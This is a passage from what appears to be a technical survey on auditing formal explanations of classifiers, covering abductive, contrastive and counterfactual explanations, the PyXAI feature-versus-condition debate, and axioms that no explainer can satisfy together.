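The choice of solver also affects runtime. For abductive explanations of boosted trees, the MaxSAT method took 3.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds at worst, while an SMT solver took 16.7 seconds on average and almost 25 minutes at worst. Letting the MaxSAT solver reuse work from earlier calls made it 2.6 times faster on average. An audit should also benefit from this reuse, since its k + 1 calls differ only in which features they fix.

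Tree depth is the main obstacle. Izza and colleagues recommend their method for trees with a depth of up to 6. They expect it to become impractical with any solver at a depth of about 8 to 10, because the formula grows exponentially with depth.

They also stopped any computation of a subset-minimal explanation that ran for more than 300 seconds. In an audit, a call that times out produces neither a witness nor a proof. If the first call times out, the auditor can't give a verdict. If the first call finds a witness but a later one times out, the explanation may be at least weakly correct, but the auditor can't tell whether it is minimal. An audit should count such cases separately, since counting them as passes would make the explainer look better than the results show.

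Neural networks are the hardest of the three families. Their solver is a neural-network verifier, which tries to prove that the class stays the same for every input in a given set. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) notes that each such query is NP-hard. An audit still needs only k + 1 queries, but finding a smallest abductive explanation can take exponentially many. Marques-Silva, in his 2026 overview, sees no observable improvement since 2019 in computing abductive explanations that hold for all inputs of a neural network. Many researchers now consider only inputs near the instance, and a verdict reached that way may not hold over all inputs.

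Some restricted networks are easier, such as neural additive models, which compute a separate score for each feature and add the scores up. A program can therefore work out the largest effect of each feature separately, and the number of queries needed to find a smallest abductive explanation then grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears in general once the model can also score small groups of features together.

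### Certified explainers

Researchers can try to prove that an explainer's code never returns a wrong answer, instead of auditing its answers one by one. An explainer with such a proof is called certified. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey reports that the initial work covered only monotonic classifiers and leaves other kinds to future research.

In a monotonic classifier, the classes have an order, and raising the value of a feature never lowers the class. The lending rule is monotonic, because an applicant never loses the loan by gaining a job, a guarantor or a house. To test a set of features, a program sets them all to their lowest values, then to their highest, and runs the classifier each time. If both runs return the original class, every input in between has that class too, so the set is invalid. Otherwise, one of the two inputs is a witness. For {1} at (1,0,0), the two inputs are (0,0,0)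 and (1,0,0), and both are refused. For {1,2}, they are (0,0,0) and (1,1,0), and the second gets the loan.

For a monotonic classifier, the auditor can thus replace each solver call with two runs of the classifier, and needs no formula. Marques-Silva reported in 2022 that one correct contrastive explanation of a monotonic classifier can be computed in polynomial time if the classifier itself runs in polynomial time. Monotonic classifiers are therefore a natural place to start with certification.

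*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a monotonic classifier the most important assumption behind the computability of logic-based explanations. This seems to confuse monotonicity of the classifier with monotonicity of validity. The tests in this section require validity to be monotone, which it is for every classifier. They work even when the classifier itself is not monotonic, as is often the case with tree ensembles.

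A proof about an explainer for monotonic classifiers shows that the returned set meets the definition if the classifier is monotonic. It does not show that a particular bank's classifier is monotonic. Suppose a bank lends only to people aged 25 to 60 and refuses an applicant of 70. The program tries the lowest and highest possible ages, gets two refusals and treats {age} as invalid, although an applicant of 40 would get the loan. The code is consistent with its proof, but the proof does not cover this bank's rule because the rule is not monotonic.

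The proof also does not establish that the function given to the explainer is the one the bank has deployed. If the two treat ties differently, a certified explainer will return correct explanations of the wrong classifier. Besides a proved deletion loop, a certified explainer for tree ensembles would need a proof that its formula matches the ensemble, including how it handles ties and rounding, and a way to check the solver's reports that no input exists.

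## Two views of what an explanation is made of: whole features or threshold conditions

A decision tree uses a patient's age only through yes-or-no tests such as "age is over 30". An explainer can therefore build its explanations from whole features, such as age, or from threshold conditions like the one in that test. The choice can change an auditor's verdict, because an explanation in which every condition is necessary may still name an unnecessary feature.

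Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva audited PyXAI in 2025 and judged its explanations as sets of whole features. PyXAI's developers, Gilles Audemard, Jean-Marie Lagniez, Pierre Marquis and Nicolas Szczepanski, build explanations from threshold conditions. In their reply to the audit, they argue that this difference accounts for most of the discrepancies, especially those over minimality.

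### The two definitions

The formulas for WCXp and CXp mention only the classifier's inputs and the classes it gives them, so they apply to a forest, a neural network or any other program. An auditor can therefore hold explainers for all of them to one standard. Features are also what people already know about themselves. For example, a loan form has a box for income, not for "income is over 30". Marques-Silva used these formulas again in 2026, as did *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026).

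PyXAI's *Contrastive Reasons*, a page of the library's documentation, defines the alternative for a random forest with two classes. Let f be the function that the forest computes, and let x be an instance with f(x) = 1. Let tₓ be the list of all conditions in the forest, each with the truth value it has for x. A part t of this list is a contrastive reason if:

1. tₓ ∖ t is not an implicant of f, and
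2. for every condition ℓ in t, the smaller list t ∖ {ℓ} does not meet requirement 1.

An implicant of f is a list of statements that together guarantee f = 1. Requirement 1 therefore means that the conditions outside t, held at their present truth values, do not guarantee the decision. This is validity applied to conditions instead of features. Requirement 2 is minimality, tested by removing each condition on its own.

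The two definitions have the same logical form. If every condition were a separate binary feature, the feature-based definition would become PyXAI's. Monotonicity and the duality with abductive explanations hold under both. PyXAI can also use a domain theory, a set of logical rules that exclude impossible combinations such as "over 30 but not over 5".

### One explanation, two verdicts

An example from PyXAI illustrates the difference with a forest that decides whether a patient can receive a certain medication. The decision is positive if the patient is over 5 and either unvaccinated or not over 30. The patient is 25 and unvaccinated, so the decision is positive. The question is why it was not negative.

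The forest contains three conditions. For this patient "over 5" is true, while "over 30" and "vaccinated" are false. An auditor who accepts PyXAI's definition reverses some of them and leaves the others alone:

| Conditions reversed | Patient described | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "over 5" | 5 or under, unvaccinated | negative |
| "over 30" | over 30, unvaccinated | positive |
| "vaccinated" | over 5 and not over 30, vaccinated | positive |
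| "over 30" and "vaccinated" | over 30, vaccinated | negative |

Reversing "over 5" alone is enough, so it is a correct explanation. Reversing "over 30" and "vaccinated" together is also enough, but reversing only one of them is not, so this pair is correct as well. Every other valid set contains "over 5" and at least one unnecessary condition.

An auditor who accepts the feature-based definition tests the same answers differently:

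1. For {age}, the auditor keeps the patient unvaccinated and lets age vary. A four-year-old gets a negative decision, so {age} is valid. Its only proper subset is the empty set, so it is correct.
2. For {vaccination}, the auditor keeps the age at 25. A vaccinated 25-year-old still gets a positive decision, so {vaccination} is invalid.
3. For {age, vaccination}, a vaccinated 31-year-old is a witness, so the set is valid. But {age} is valid too, so {age, vaccination} is redundant.

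The explanation "over 30 and vaccinated" names two features, age and vaccination. It is correct under PyXAI's definition but redundant under the audit's feature-based definition. The difference appears when the auditor tries to drop vaccination. Under the feature-based definition, age can then take any value, including 4. Under PyXAI's, "over 5" must stay true because the explanation doesn't name that condition, so age cannot be 4.

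Changing the unit can make a correct explanation redundant but not invalid. Suppose a set of conditions is valid and its witness is a patient who could exist. That patient differs from the original only in conditions on the named features, so any other feature can return to its original value without crossing a threshold, which leaves the decision unchanged. The resulting patient is a witness for the set of named features. So if an audit finds that a set of features is invalid, the choice of unit alone can't explain why.

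### Whether the reader learns how to change a feature

The PyXAI team objects that {age} does not show which ages would work. A 26-year-old would get the same decision as a 25-year-old. An explainer could also return its witness, but "age 4" gives only one age that works, not the boundary at 5.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, three of the audit's four authors, accept much of this criticism in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025). They consider a classifier that predicts a high risk of disease for anyone who is at least 60 and weighs at least 80 kg. For a patient of 65 who weighs 85 kg, {age} is a correct contrastive explanation. They call it "perfectly valid" but say that it gives the user "little to no insight" into how to change the prediction, because any age from 60 to 80 would leave the prediction the same.

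A correct set of conditions shows which way a feature must change and what threshold it must cross. Each condition is either true or false, so reversing all the conditions in the set must produce the other class. "Age at most 5" therefore works for every such age, provided that the forest's other conditions keep their truth values.

That proviso can mislead a reader. Suppose the medication rule also allowed the drug for everyone over 60. "Over 30 and vaccinated" would still be a correct explanation for the 25-year-old, because the unnamed condition "over 60" stays false. But a vaccinated 70-year-old, who is also over 30, would get a positive decision. A reader couldn't tell this from the explanation, because it doesn't mention the threshold at 60.

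PyXAI presents "over 30 and vaccinated" as preferable to "age at most 5" because a 25-year-old can't become younger. It describes the first as waiting five years and getting vaccinated, though a patient who has just turned 30 is not yet over 30. The advice is also odd because this patient has been allowed the medication and would be working towards a refusal.

The better argument for using conditions concerns a doctor checking the forest. Over features, the only abductive explanation of the decision is {age}, because being 25 guarantees it. A doctor may see nothing wrong with giving the medication to a 25-year-old. Over conditions, there are two abductive explanations, "over 5 and not over 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". A doctor who knows that children must not have this medication can see from either one that the forest would give it to a six-year-old.

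The first of these explanations covers everyone that "age 25" covers, and more. The second covers unvaccinated people of any age over 5 but not a vaccinated 25-year-old, so neither it nor "age 25" is more general than the other. An auditor who works with whole features would call the second explanation redundant because it names vaccination as well as age, even though it shows a fault that the correct explanation {age} does not show.

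### Whether equivalent forests get the same explanations

Two forests can contain different trees and still give every input the same class. Under the feature-based definition, two such forests always have the same explanations, because the formulas refer to the function κ and not to the trees that compute it. PyXAI's definition refers to the conditions in the trees, so the two forests can have different explanations.

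Suppose a second forest computes the medication rule but also tests whether the patient is over 10 and whether they are over 18, though neither test affects the outcome. Lowering a 25-year-old's age to 5 or under now reverses three conditions, "over 5", "over 10" and "over 18", because anyone who is not over 5 is also not over 10 or 18. Making the patient over 30 and vaccinated still reverses only two. An explainer that looks for the fewest conditions to reverse and respects the domain theory would return "age at most 5" for the first forest and "over 30 and vaccinated" for the second.

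This matters for PyXAI because, according to its documentation, for random forests it can compute only the contrastive reasons with the fewest conditions. Two banks with the same lending rule could therefore give the same applicant different advice if their forests contain different unused thresholds.

The problem comes more from counting conditions than from using them. Both explanations are subset-minimal in both forests. An extra threshold that never affects the decision can add a condition to an explanation, but it cannot add or remove a way to reach the other class if the explainer applies the domain theory. An explainer that listed all subset-minimal explanations and converted them into ranges would give the same list for both forests.

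One advantage of counting conditions instead of features is that the count partly reflects distance. A change in income that crosses ten thresholds counts for more than one that crosses a single threshold. But the count depends on where the trees' thresholds lie, which may have little to do with how hard the change is for the applicant.

### What a layperson can use

Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) say in *PyXAI* that they designed the library for people who are not machine-learning specialists but may know the subject of the decisions. A user can set PyXAI to discard contrastive explanations that contain characteristics nobody can change, or abductive ones that contain characteristics the user doesn't understand. In slides for a talk in Nagoya, Audemard, Marquis and colleagues (2026) add that a doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same decision, and that no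 general definition of a good explanation exists.

For a small table of data, a layperson could probably use an explanation made of either features or conditions. "Income over 30" is no harder to read than "income", and it is more useful to someone deciding what to do. But when a forest has many thresholds, searching for an explanation made of conditions is potentially much harder than searching for one made of features, even though the forest is the same. In one experiment in the slides, the dataset has 13 features, which yield about 230 conditions per forest on average. There are 8,192 possible sets of features, but more than 10⁶⁹ possible sets of 230 conditions.

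A more extreme case in PyXAI's documentation is a forest of 100 trees that uses 29,013 conditions to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s in 784-pixel images. PyXAI reached its ten-second time limit and returned an approximate contrastive explanation. After conversion into ranges, the explanation involved 57 pixels, with entries such as pixel 153 ≤ 1.5 and pixel 161 > 0.5. According to the documentation, an answer returned at the time limit can contain redundant conditions, so an auditor should not assume it is minimal under either definition.

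Few people could learn anything from that list. Removing the thresholds would not help much, because 57 pixel numbers are no easier to read than 57 pixel ranges.

### Explanations with ranges of values

The feature-based group has its own way of adding thresholds. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2024), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an abductive explanation X and give each feature j in it a set of values Eⱼ, which includes the instance's own value. The result is an inflated abductive explanation if the ranges still guarantee the class:

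∀x [ (xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for every feature j in X) → κ(x) = c ]

Each Eⱼ must also be as large as possible, so that adding any other value would break the guarantee. In one of their examples, a student's final score is either the mark for an optional project or a weighted average of the quiz, exam and homework marks, whichever is higher. The student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, and gets a B (at least 7 and below 9). The quiz and project marks are enough to guarantee the B. Inflation widens "quiz 5 and project 8" to "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8".

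The algorithm widens each range in small steps, using a solver to check after each step that the guarantee still holds. It stopped at 6.6, short of the true boundary of 6.67, because the step was 0.2 and a quiz mark of 6.8 could lead to an A. Larger steps are faster but give narrower ranges. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) avoids this trade-off by using an optimiser to find each end of a range in one step. Tree ensembles don't need such steps, because their thresholds already divide each feature into a finite list of intervals.

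For contrastive explanations, the range contains the new values instead. An inflated contrastive explanation gives each feature j in Y a set Gⱼ that excludes its present value, and requires:

∃x [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y) ∧ (xⱼ ∈ Gⱼ for every feature j in Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c ]

Izza and colleagues inflated both abductive and contrastive explanations for 35 random forests of 100 trees each. Inflating an abductive explanation took 7.72 seconds on average and 144 seconds at worst. Inflating a contrastive one took less than a second for 33 of the 35 datasets and 2.25 seconds at worst, so the extra information takes little time to compute.

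For the 65-year-old patient at high risk of disease, the 2025 paper recommends the age range "at least 20 and under 60", where 20 is the lowest age in the data. Every age in this range leads to a low-risk prediction. The formula alone doesn't ensure this, since it requires only one age in the range to produce that prediction. It would accept a range where most ages don't, or one containing only the age of 40. The paper's goal of shrinking contrastive ranges as far as possible would, taken literally, leave a single age.

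The recommended range comes from an extended form of duality, which requires that the contrastive range not overlap the abductive one. The largest abductive range for age is 60 to 80, and removing it from the full range of 20 to 80 leaves the ages under 60. This method does not always give a range in which every value changes the decision. In the medication example, the inflated abductive explanation is "over 5 and not over 30", and removing it leaves two groups of ages, 5 or under and over 30. But an unvaccinated patient over 30 still gets a positive decision, so the second group is wrong as advice. An explainer would need a further check to reduce the range to 5 or under.

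Inflated explanations thus only partly reconcile the two views. They supply the thresholds that PyXAI's authors found lacking in {age}, and they depend on the function rather than the trees. But the 2025 definition requires the named features to form a correct explanation under the original, feature-based definition. {age, vaccination} is redundant, so "over 30 and vaccinated" doesn't qualify, even if its ranges are useful.

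The same restriction affects the search for the most general explanation. In the 2025 paper, Izza and colleagues look for the inflated abductive explanation that covers the largest part of the input space. If ages in the medication example run from 0 to 100, "over 5 and not over 30" covers a quarter of the space. "Over 5 and unvaccinated" covers almost half, because it includes 95% of the ages for one of the two vaccination values. The definition excludes it because age alone forms an abductive explanation, so the first explanation counts as more general even though it covers less of the space.

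A variant of the 2024 algorithm would have found the other explanation. Izza and colleagues remark that the algorithm could start from all the features instead of an abductive explanation, and that the features still restricted at the end would then form an abductive explanation. This does not hold in the medication example. If the algorithm widens age first, while keeping the patient unvaccinated, the range grows to everyone over 5. It then can't allow vaccinated patients, because a vaccinated 40-year-old gets a negative decision. Both features remain restricted, and the result is PyXAI's "over 5 and unvaccinated", which an auditor using whole features would call redundant.

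### Visual concepts

For images, neither pixels nor pixel thresholds mean much to people. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as the units of explanation. They split a neural network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, which assigns a class to that list. Using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, they find a direction in the encoder's output for each concept. They can then erase a concept by changing the output so that it no longer points in that direction.

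A weak contrastive explanation is now a set of concepts such that erasing some or all of them, while keeping every other concept, changes the class. A correct one is still subset-minimal. For ship images that the network classified correctly, one explanation was "bay" and "countryside" together.

Testing a set of concepts directly could require trying every combination of erasures. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run of the head by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. If that holds and erasing the whole set leaves the prediction unchanged, erasing any part of the set will too. They support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it for every network, so these explanations are less certain to be minimal than if a solver had proved it.

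In experiments by Canizales and colleagues with three image classifiers, a few short explanations accounted for the predictions on most of the images in a group. A list of two concepts is easier to read than a list of 57 pixels. But the witness is an edited list of numbers inside the network, and there may be no image that produces it. The researchers also acknowledge that erasing one concept can, in practice, change the strength of others. When that happens, an auditor can't be sure that the named concepts alone were responsible for the new class.

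## The view that an explanation must guarantee the change

A correct contrastive explanation shows that some change to the named features alters the class, but other changes to them may not. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, borrow an example from Miller in which a creature with six legs and four wings is probably a bee. With three wings it would still be taken for a bee that had lost one, but with two wings it might be a fly. For a classifier that follows this pattern, {wings} is a correct explanation of "bee", although it doesn't specify how many wings would change the class.

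Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, object that when features have more than two values, such an explanation shows only that some change exists. They call it "of no use to a human user", which is too strong, because knowing which features must change is somewhat useful even without knowing their new values.

### Counterfactual points

The simplest remedy is to return a counterfactual point, which is an altered input that gets another class. For example, "With an income of 50 and everything else unchanged, you would have got the loan" describes such a point. The returned point is called "valid" if the classifier does give it the other class. Explainers choose among valid points by closeness, which some measure by counting the changed features and others by adding up how far each feature has moved.

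An auditor can turn a point into a set of features by listing the features on which it differs from the instance. The point is a witness for that set, so a valid point always gives a valid set, though the set may be redundant. In the lending rule, an explainer might return (1,1,1) for the refused applicant (1,0,0), who has only a permanent job. The point is valid, but it adds both a guarantor and a house when either would be enough, so {2,3} is redundant.

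Putting the changed values back one at a time is a quick test for redundancy that needs only the classifier. Without the guarantor, (1,1,1) becomes (1,0,1), which still gets the loan. However, a point can pass this test and still give a redundant set. At the bank that adds income to five times the years of employment, the applicant with an income of 40 and two years could receive the point "income 45, three years". Putting either value back lowers the total to 55, below the required 60. But {income, employment} is redundant, because raising her income to 50 would be enough on its own. To detect this, the auditor has to search over new values as well as old ones.

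Ignatiev and colleagues compared three explainers that return points. DiCE samples altered inputs at random and then tries to reduce the number of changes. Growing Spheres samples in widening shells around the instance until it finds another class. The third, an optimisation method proposed by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, looks for a small total change. The test covered 3,755 decisions from 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. Each dataset had two classifiers, an ensemble of boosted trees and a small neural network.

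The experiment was not designed as an audit, but the last column of the results also gives the share of valid points that were certainly redundant. For each valid point, the researchers computed an abductive explanation of its class. If that explanation leaves out a changed feature, the feature can return to its old value without affecting the class, so the change was unnecessary.

| Explainer | Classifier | Valid points, of 3,755 | Features changed (mean) | Redundant, at least |
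|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | boosted trees | 3,754 | 2.31 | 22.6% |
| DiCE | neural network | 3,755 | 2.08 | 9.2% |
| Growing Spheres | boosted trees | 3,755 | 3.51 | 0.7% |
| Growing Spheres | neural network | 3,692 | 9.84 | 6.1% |
| Wachter method | boosted trees | 3,461 | 20.59 | 99.2% |
| Wachter method | neural network | 3,357 | 20.12 | 82.6% |

DiCE would have scored almost perfectly in an audit of validity alone, even though at least a fifth of its points for boosted trees included a needless change. The true share may be much higher. Growing Spheres changed almost ten features on average for the neural networks, while correct contrastive explanations of the same decisions averaged 1.88 features.

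It is fair to judge the Wachter method by the number of changed features, even though it is designed to keep the total change small, because returning a feature to its old value also reduces the total change. Its redundant points were therefore not the closest ones by its own measure either. For boosted trees, about half of the changed features in these points could have been returned to their old values together without losing the new class. One likely reason is that the implementation's target probability for the new class was 1, when a much smaller probability would have been enough to change the decision.

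### All the nearest changed inputs

A point is one example, and another input just as close might be more useful to the applicant. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, apply Stalnaker and Lewis's view to classifiers with two-valued features, again judging closeness by the number of changed features. The conditional "if A were true, B would be true" holds for an instance when, among the inputs that satisfy A, B is true of all those closest to the instance.

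Their example is Alice, who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or property owners, so it rejects her. "If Alice owned a property, she would be accepted" is true, because the most similar input in which she is an owner changes nothing else, and the classifier accepts it. "If Alice owned a property or had no job, she would be accepted" is false, because two inputs are equally close and the classifier rejects the one in which she has no job. A test that required only one of the closest inputs to be accepted would pass the second claim.

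Ignatiev and colleagues use this account to define a closest-world explanation. It lists, joined by "or", all the inputs that get another class and differ from the instance in as few features as possible. For (1,0,0), three inputs differ in one feature, and two of them, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), get class 1. With the unchanged values left out, the explanation is "x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1".

An applicant could easily misread that. The bank refuses someone with a guarantor but no permanent job, (0,1,0), even though this input also satisfies "x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1". The conditional is still true, because (0,1,0) is not among the closest inputs. So the explanation applies to the applicant only if she changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

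These lists can also become very long. In the experiment with boosted trees, the program had five minutes for each decision and failed to finish 428 of the 3,755 lists. The completed lists had a median of 19 inputs and a maximum of 17,697. The researchers did not try to make such lists for the neural networks, whose features can take infinitely many values that do not divide into a finite number of intervals, as they do for tree ensembles.

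### Adding the conditions that make the change certain

Ignatiev and colleagues propose the conjunctive counterfactual explanation (CFXp) as a more practical way to guarantee a change. It has three parts: a set Y of features to change, a witness w that supplies their new values, and a set S of other features that must keep their present values. They call S the support. Any feature in neither Y nor S is free to take any value. With F for the set of all features, the weak version is:

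weak CFXp(Y): ∃S ⊆ F ∖ Y, ∃w [ (wᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y) ∧ ∀x [ (xᵢ = wᵢ for every i in Y) ∧ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) ≠ c ] ]

The first condition on w is the usual one for a witness. The rest requires that every input with the new values on Y and the old values on S get a class other than c. As before, the full version also requires that no proper subset of Y meet the condition. A targeted version replaces "κ(x) ≠ c" with "κ(x) = q" for a chosen class q, such as approval.

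The sets Y that meet this definition are exactly the valid contrastive explanations. If Y has a witness, S can include every feature outside Y, so the guarantee has to cover only the witness, which gets another class by definition. Conversely, if Y meets the definition, the witness w has the new values on Y and the old ones on S, so the guarantee covers it and Y is valid. The subset-minimal sets are therefore the same too, and this form of guarantee changes only what the explainer must supply along with the features.

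A support that includes everything is not much help, since it covers only one input. The construction therefore looks for a smaller one:

1. Find a correct contrastive explanation Y and a witness w, using the deletion loop that starts from all features.
2. Fix every feature at its value in w. Go through the features outside Y and free each one if the remaining fixed values still guarantee the class of w.
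3. Return Y, w and the features outside Y that are still fixed. These are the support.

Step 2 computes an abductive explanation of the witness. It can skip the features in Y because every set that guarantees the witness's class must contain all of them. If such a set left out a feature in Y, that feature could return to its old value without changing the class. Y would then have a smaller valid subset, which is impossible because Y is subset-minimal. This argument doesn't hold for redundant sets, which is why the abductive explanations could identify so many redundant points in the comparison of explainers.

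For (1,0,0), suppose step 1 returns {2} with the witness (1,1,0). In step 2, freeing feature 1 would allow (0,1,0), which gets class 0, so feature 1 stays fixed. Freeing feature 3 then allows (1,1,1), which gets class 1, so feature 3 can vary. The result is Y = {2} and S = {1}, so setting x₂ to 1 while x₁ stays at 1 guarantees class 1, whatever x₃ is. For the loan, a guarantor is enough as long as the applicant keeps her permanent job, whether or not she also buys a house. If step 1 returns {3} instead, the support is empty, because a house is enough whatever the values of the other two features.

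The applicant can see from the support, but not from {2} or the point (1,1,0), that leaving her job would undo the benefit of finding a guarantor.

But the guarantee applies only to the new values in the witness. An explanation based on an income of 50 does not guarantee the change at 55, even if every sensible bank would accept that income too. This matters less for tree ensembles, where each new value represents a whole interval.

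### How much the guarantees covered

The researchers computed one conjunctive explanation for each of the 3,755 decisions and each type of classifier. The boosted ensembles had 50 trees per class, and the networks had two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. They used a MaxSAT solver for the trees and a mixed-integer programming optimiser for the networks. Every computation finished within the limits.

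| | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 2.10 s | 0.31 s |
| Features to change (mean) | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| Features in the support (mean) | 8.24 | 20.58 |
| Features free to vary (mean share) | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Explanations that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% |

The guarantees are much broader for trees than for networks, partly because features that the trees never use are always free. The ensemble for a DNA dataset called promoters uses only one of 58 features. The other 57 (98.3%) are free, but they have no effect on the classifier. The average share of free features falls from 58.3% to 48.9% when only the features that the ensembles use are counted.

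For more than a fifth of the network decisions, every feature outside Y had to stay fixed, so the guarantee covered only the witness itself. This was partly due to the choice of witness. About 35% of the witnesses lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, where small changes to other features can reverse the decision. The researchers then chose witnesses that gave the new class the largest possible lead while changing only the features in Y. This took 4 milliseconds per decision, raised the share of free features to 22.2% and cut the share of explanations covering only the witness to 11.8%. However, a larger lead may require larger changes, such as a higher income than the applicant needs, and she might prefer a smaller change even if more of her other features had to stay fixed.

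Guaranteeing the change usually did not require changing more features. For boosted trees, the conjunctive explanation changed no more features than DiCE's point in 87.2% of cases, and for networks in 79.9%. The shares for the other two explainers were above 95%. But DiCE changed fewer features on some datasets. For the network trained on promoters, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average, and the conjunctive explanations changed 6.1. That can happen because the conjunctive explanations are only subset-minimal, while DiCE looks for points with few changes. DiCE was also about four times faster for the boosted trees.

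### Demands that no explainer can meet together

Some demands are impossible to combine, however good the explainer is. Amgoud and Cooper state nine properties, which they call axioms, and identify seven combinations that no explainer can satisfy for every classifier and instance. In their framework an explanation is a set of feature values, such as "temperature: hot". Six of the axioms matter most here:

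| Axiom | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Success | Every decision has at least one explanation. |
| Feasibility | The explanation lists only values that the instance has now. |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing all the listed values, and nothing else, always alters the class. |
| Novelty | The explanation lists only values that the instance does not have. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the listed values into the instance alters the class. |
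| Strong Validity | Every input with the listed values gets another class. |

No explainer can satisfy Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity together, so it cannot name the present values responsible for every decision and also guarantee that any change to those values will change the decision. Amgoud and Cooper describe a classifier that suggests an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. A hot day would change this to the beach, but a mild one would not. Skiing instead of reading would change it to the mountain, but climbing would not. Changing both doesn't guarantee another outing either, because mild weather and skiing also lead to the cinema. An explainer that must guarantee a change therefore can't explain this decision, although {temperature} and {activity} are both correct contrastive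 explanations. Amgoud and Cooper's list of minimal changes for this case includes "hot" but leaves out "skiing", which seems to be an oversight.

Success, Novelty and Strong Validity also conflict. In a proof by Amgoud and Cooper, feature a is 0 or 1, feature b is 0, 1 or 2, and only the input with a = 0 and b = 1 gets class 1. The instance has a = 1 and b = 1. Changing a to 0 gives class 1, but only if b stays at 1. An explanation that guarantees the change must therefore include b = 1, which violates Novelty because the instance already has that value.

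Conjunctive explanations avoid this second conflict by giving up Novelty for part of the answer. Here a is the feature to change and b is the support. The new value of a and the present value of b together satisfy Strong Validity, while the new value of a alone satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity. Success also holds, because every decision of a classifier that isn't constant has such an explanation. The applicant gets her guarantee, but it depends on features she wasn't planning to change keeping their present values.

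A third conflict concerns explanations of a whole class. The axiom of Equivalence requires that everybody with the same result get the same explanation. In the lending rule, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) both get the loan but have no value in common, so no non-empty explanation that lists present values can apply to both.

Sceptical Validity is informative only for explanations that list present values. If an explanation lists only new values, there are no present values to change, so the axiom holds automatically. Amgoud and Cooper therefore count explainers that return ordinary counterfactual points as satisfying it, even though each point guarantees the change only at that point.

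### What an auditor would have to test

Each view leads to a different test, so an auditor has to know which promise the explainer makes:

| The explainer returns | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|
| A contrastive explanation | The set has a witness, and no set with one feature fewer has one. |
| A counterfactual point | The classifier gives the point another class. If the explainer promises the closest point, no closer input gets another class. |
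| A closest-world explanation | Every listed input gets another class, no closer input does, and the list omits none at the same distance. |
| A conjunctive counterfactual explanation | The features form a correct contrastive explanation, the witness is genuine, and no input with the fixed values gets the old class. |
| Present values under Sceptical Validity | No input that differs in all the named features, and in no others, keeps the old class. |

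Testing a single point takes the least computation, because the classifier runs only once. Guarantees about all inputs are harder to check. Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking Strong Validity or closeness is co-NP-complete when the classifier is an arbitrary logical formula. The auditor must show that no counterexample exists, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Sceptical Validity is easy to check when features have two values, because there is only one way to change them all, but checking it is co-NP-complete in general.

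They also state that an auditor can check a contrastive explanation in linear time if it comes with its new values. This seems to be a mistake. If an explanation changes all n two-valued features, it is minimal only if none of the other 2ⁿ − 2 possible changes alters the class. Checking this for an arbitrary formula is as hard as proving that the formula has no solution.

The shortcut of removing one feature at a time fails under Sceptical Validity, because adding a feature can destroy the guarantee and adding another can restore it. Suppose the class depends on whether the number of 1s among three features is odd. Changing any one feature or all three alters the class, but changing any two does not. An auditor who removed single features from {1,2,3} would find that no pair qualifies and wrongly conclude that the set is minimal, even though each feature qualifies on its own.

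Conjunctive explanations can also contain errors that an audit of the features alone would miss. For (1,0,0), an explainer might return {2} with an empty support. The feature set is correct, but the single input (0,1,0), which has a guarantor and gets no loan, is enough to prove the guarantee false. If the explainer returned the support {1,3} instead, the guarantee would be true but too narrow. The applicant might then turn down a house for fear of losing the loan.

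## Which inputs count in the test

Most of the tests so far let the solver combine feature values freely. Since validity requires only one witness, the verdict depends on which inputs the solver may return. If A is the set of admitted inputs, the condition becomes:

WCXp_A(Y): ∃x ∈ A [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c ]

Admitting fewer inputs can remove witnesses but cannot add any. An invalid set therefore stays invalid, and a correct set either stays correct or becomes invalid. A redundant set may stay redundant, become invalid if it loses its own witnesses, or become correct if the smaller sets inside it lose theirs.

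The auditor can still remove one feature at a time, because validity is monotone for any set A of admitted inputs, but each solver call needs one extra constraint. The duality with abductive explanations also still holds. But if no admitted input is assigned a different class, even the set of all features is invalid, and the decision has no contrastive explanation.

### All combinations of values

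The simplest choice is to admit every combination of feature values. The auditor then needs to know only the range of each feature, though the range can affect whether an explanation is valid. If a classifier changes its decision only for ages above 150, the explanation {age} is valid when age can be any number and invalid when the form accepts ages only up to 120.

The drawback is that a witness may describe a person who could not exist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example based on census data. Its classifier predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Among the rest, it predicts a low income for men who are not listed as husbands and a high income for everyone else. One man is separated and listed as "not in family", so he gets the low prediction. Changing only his marital status to "married" raises it, so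 {marital status} is a correct explanation. The witness, however, is a married man who is still listed as "not in family".

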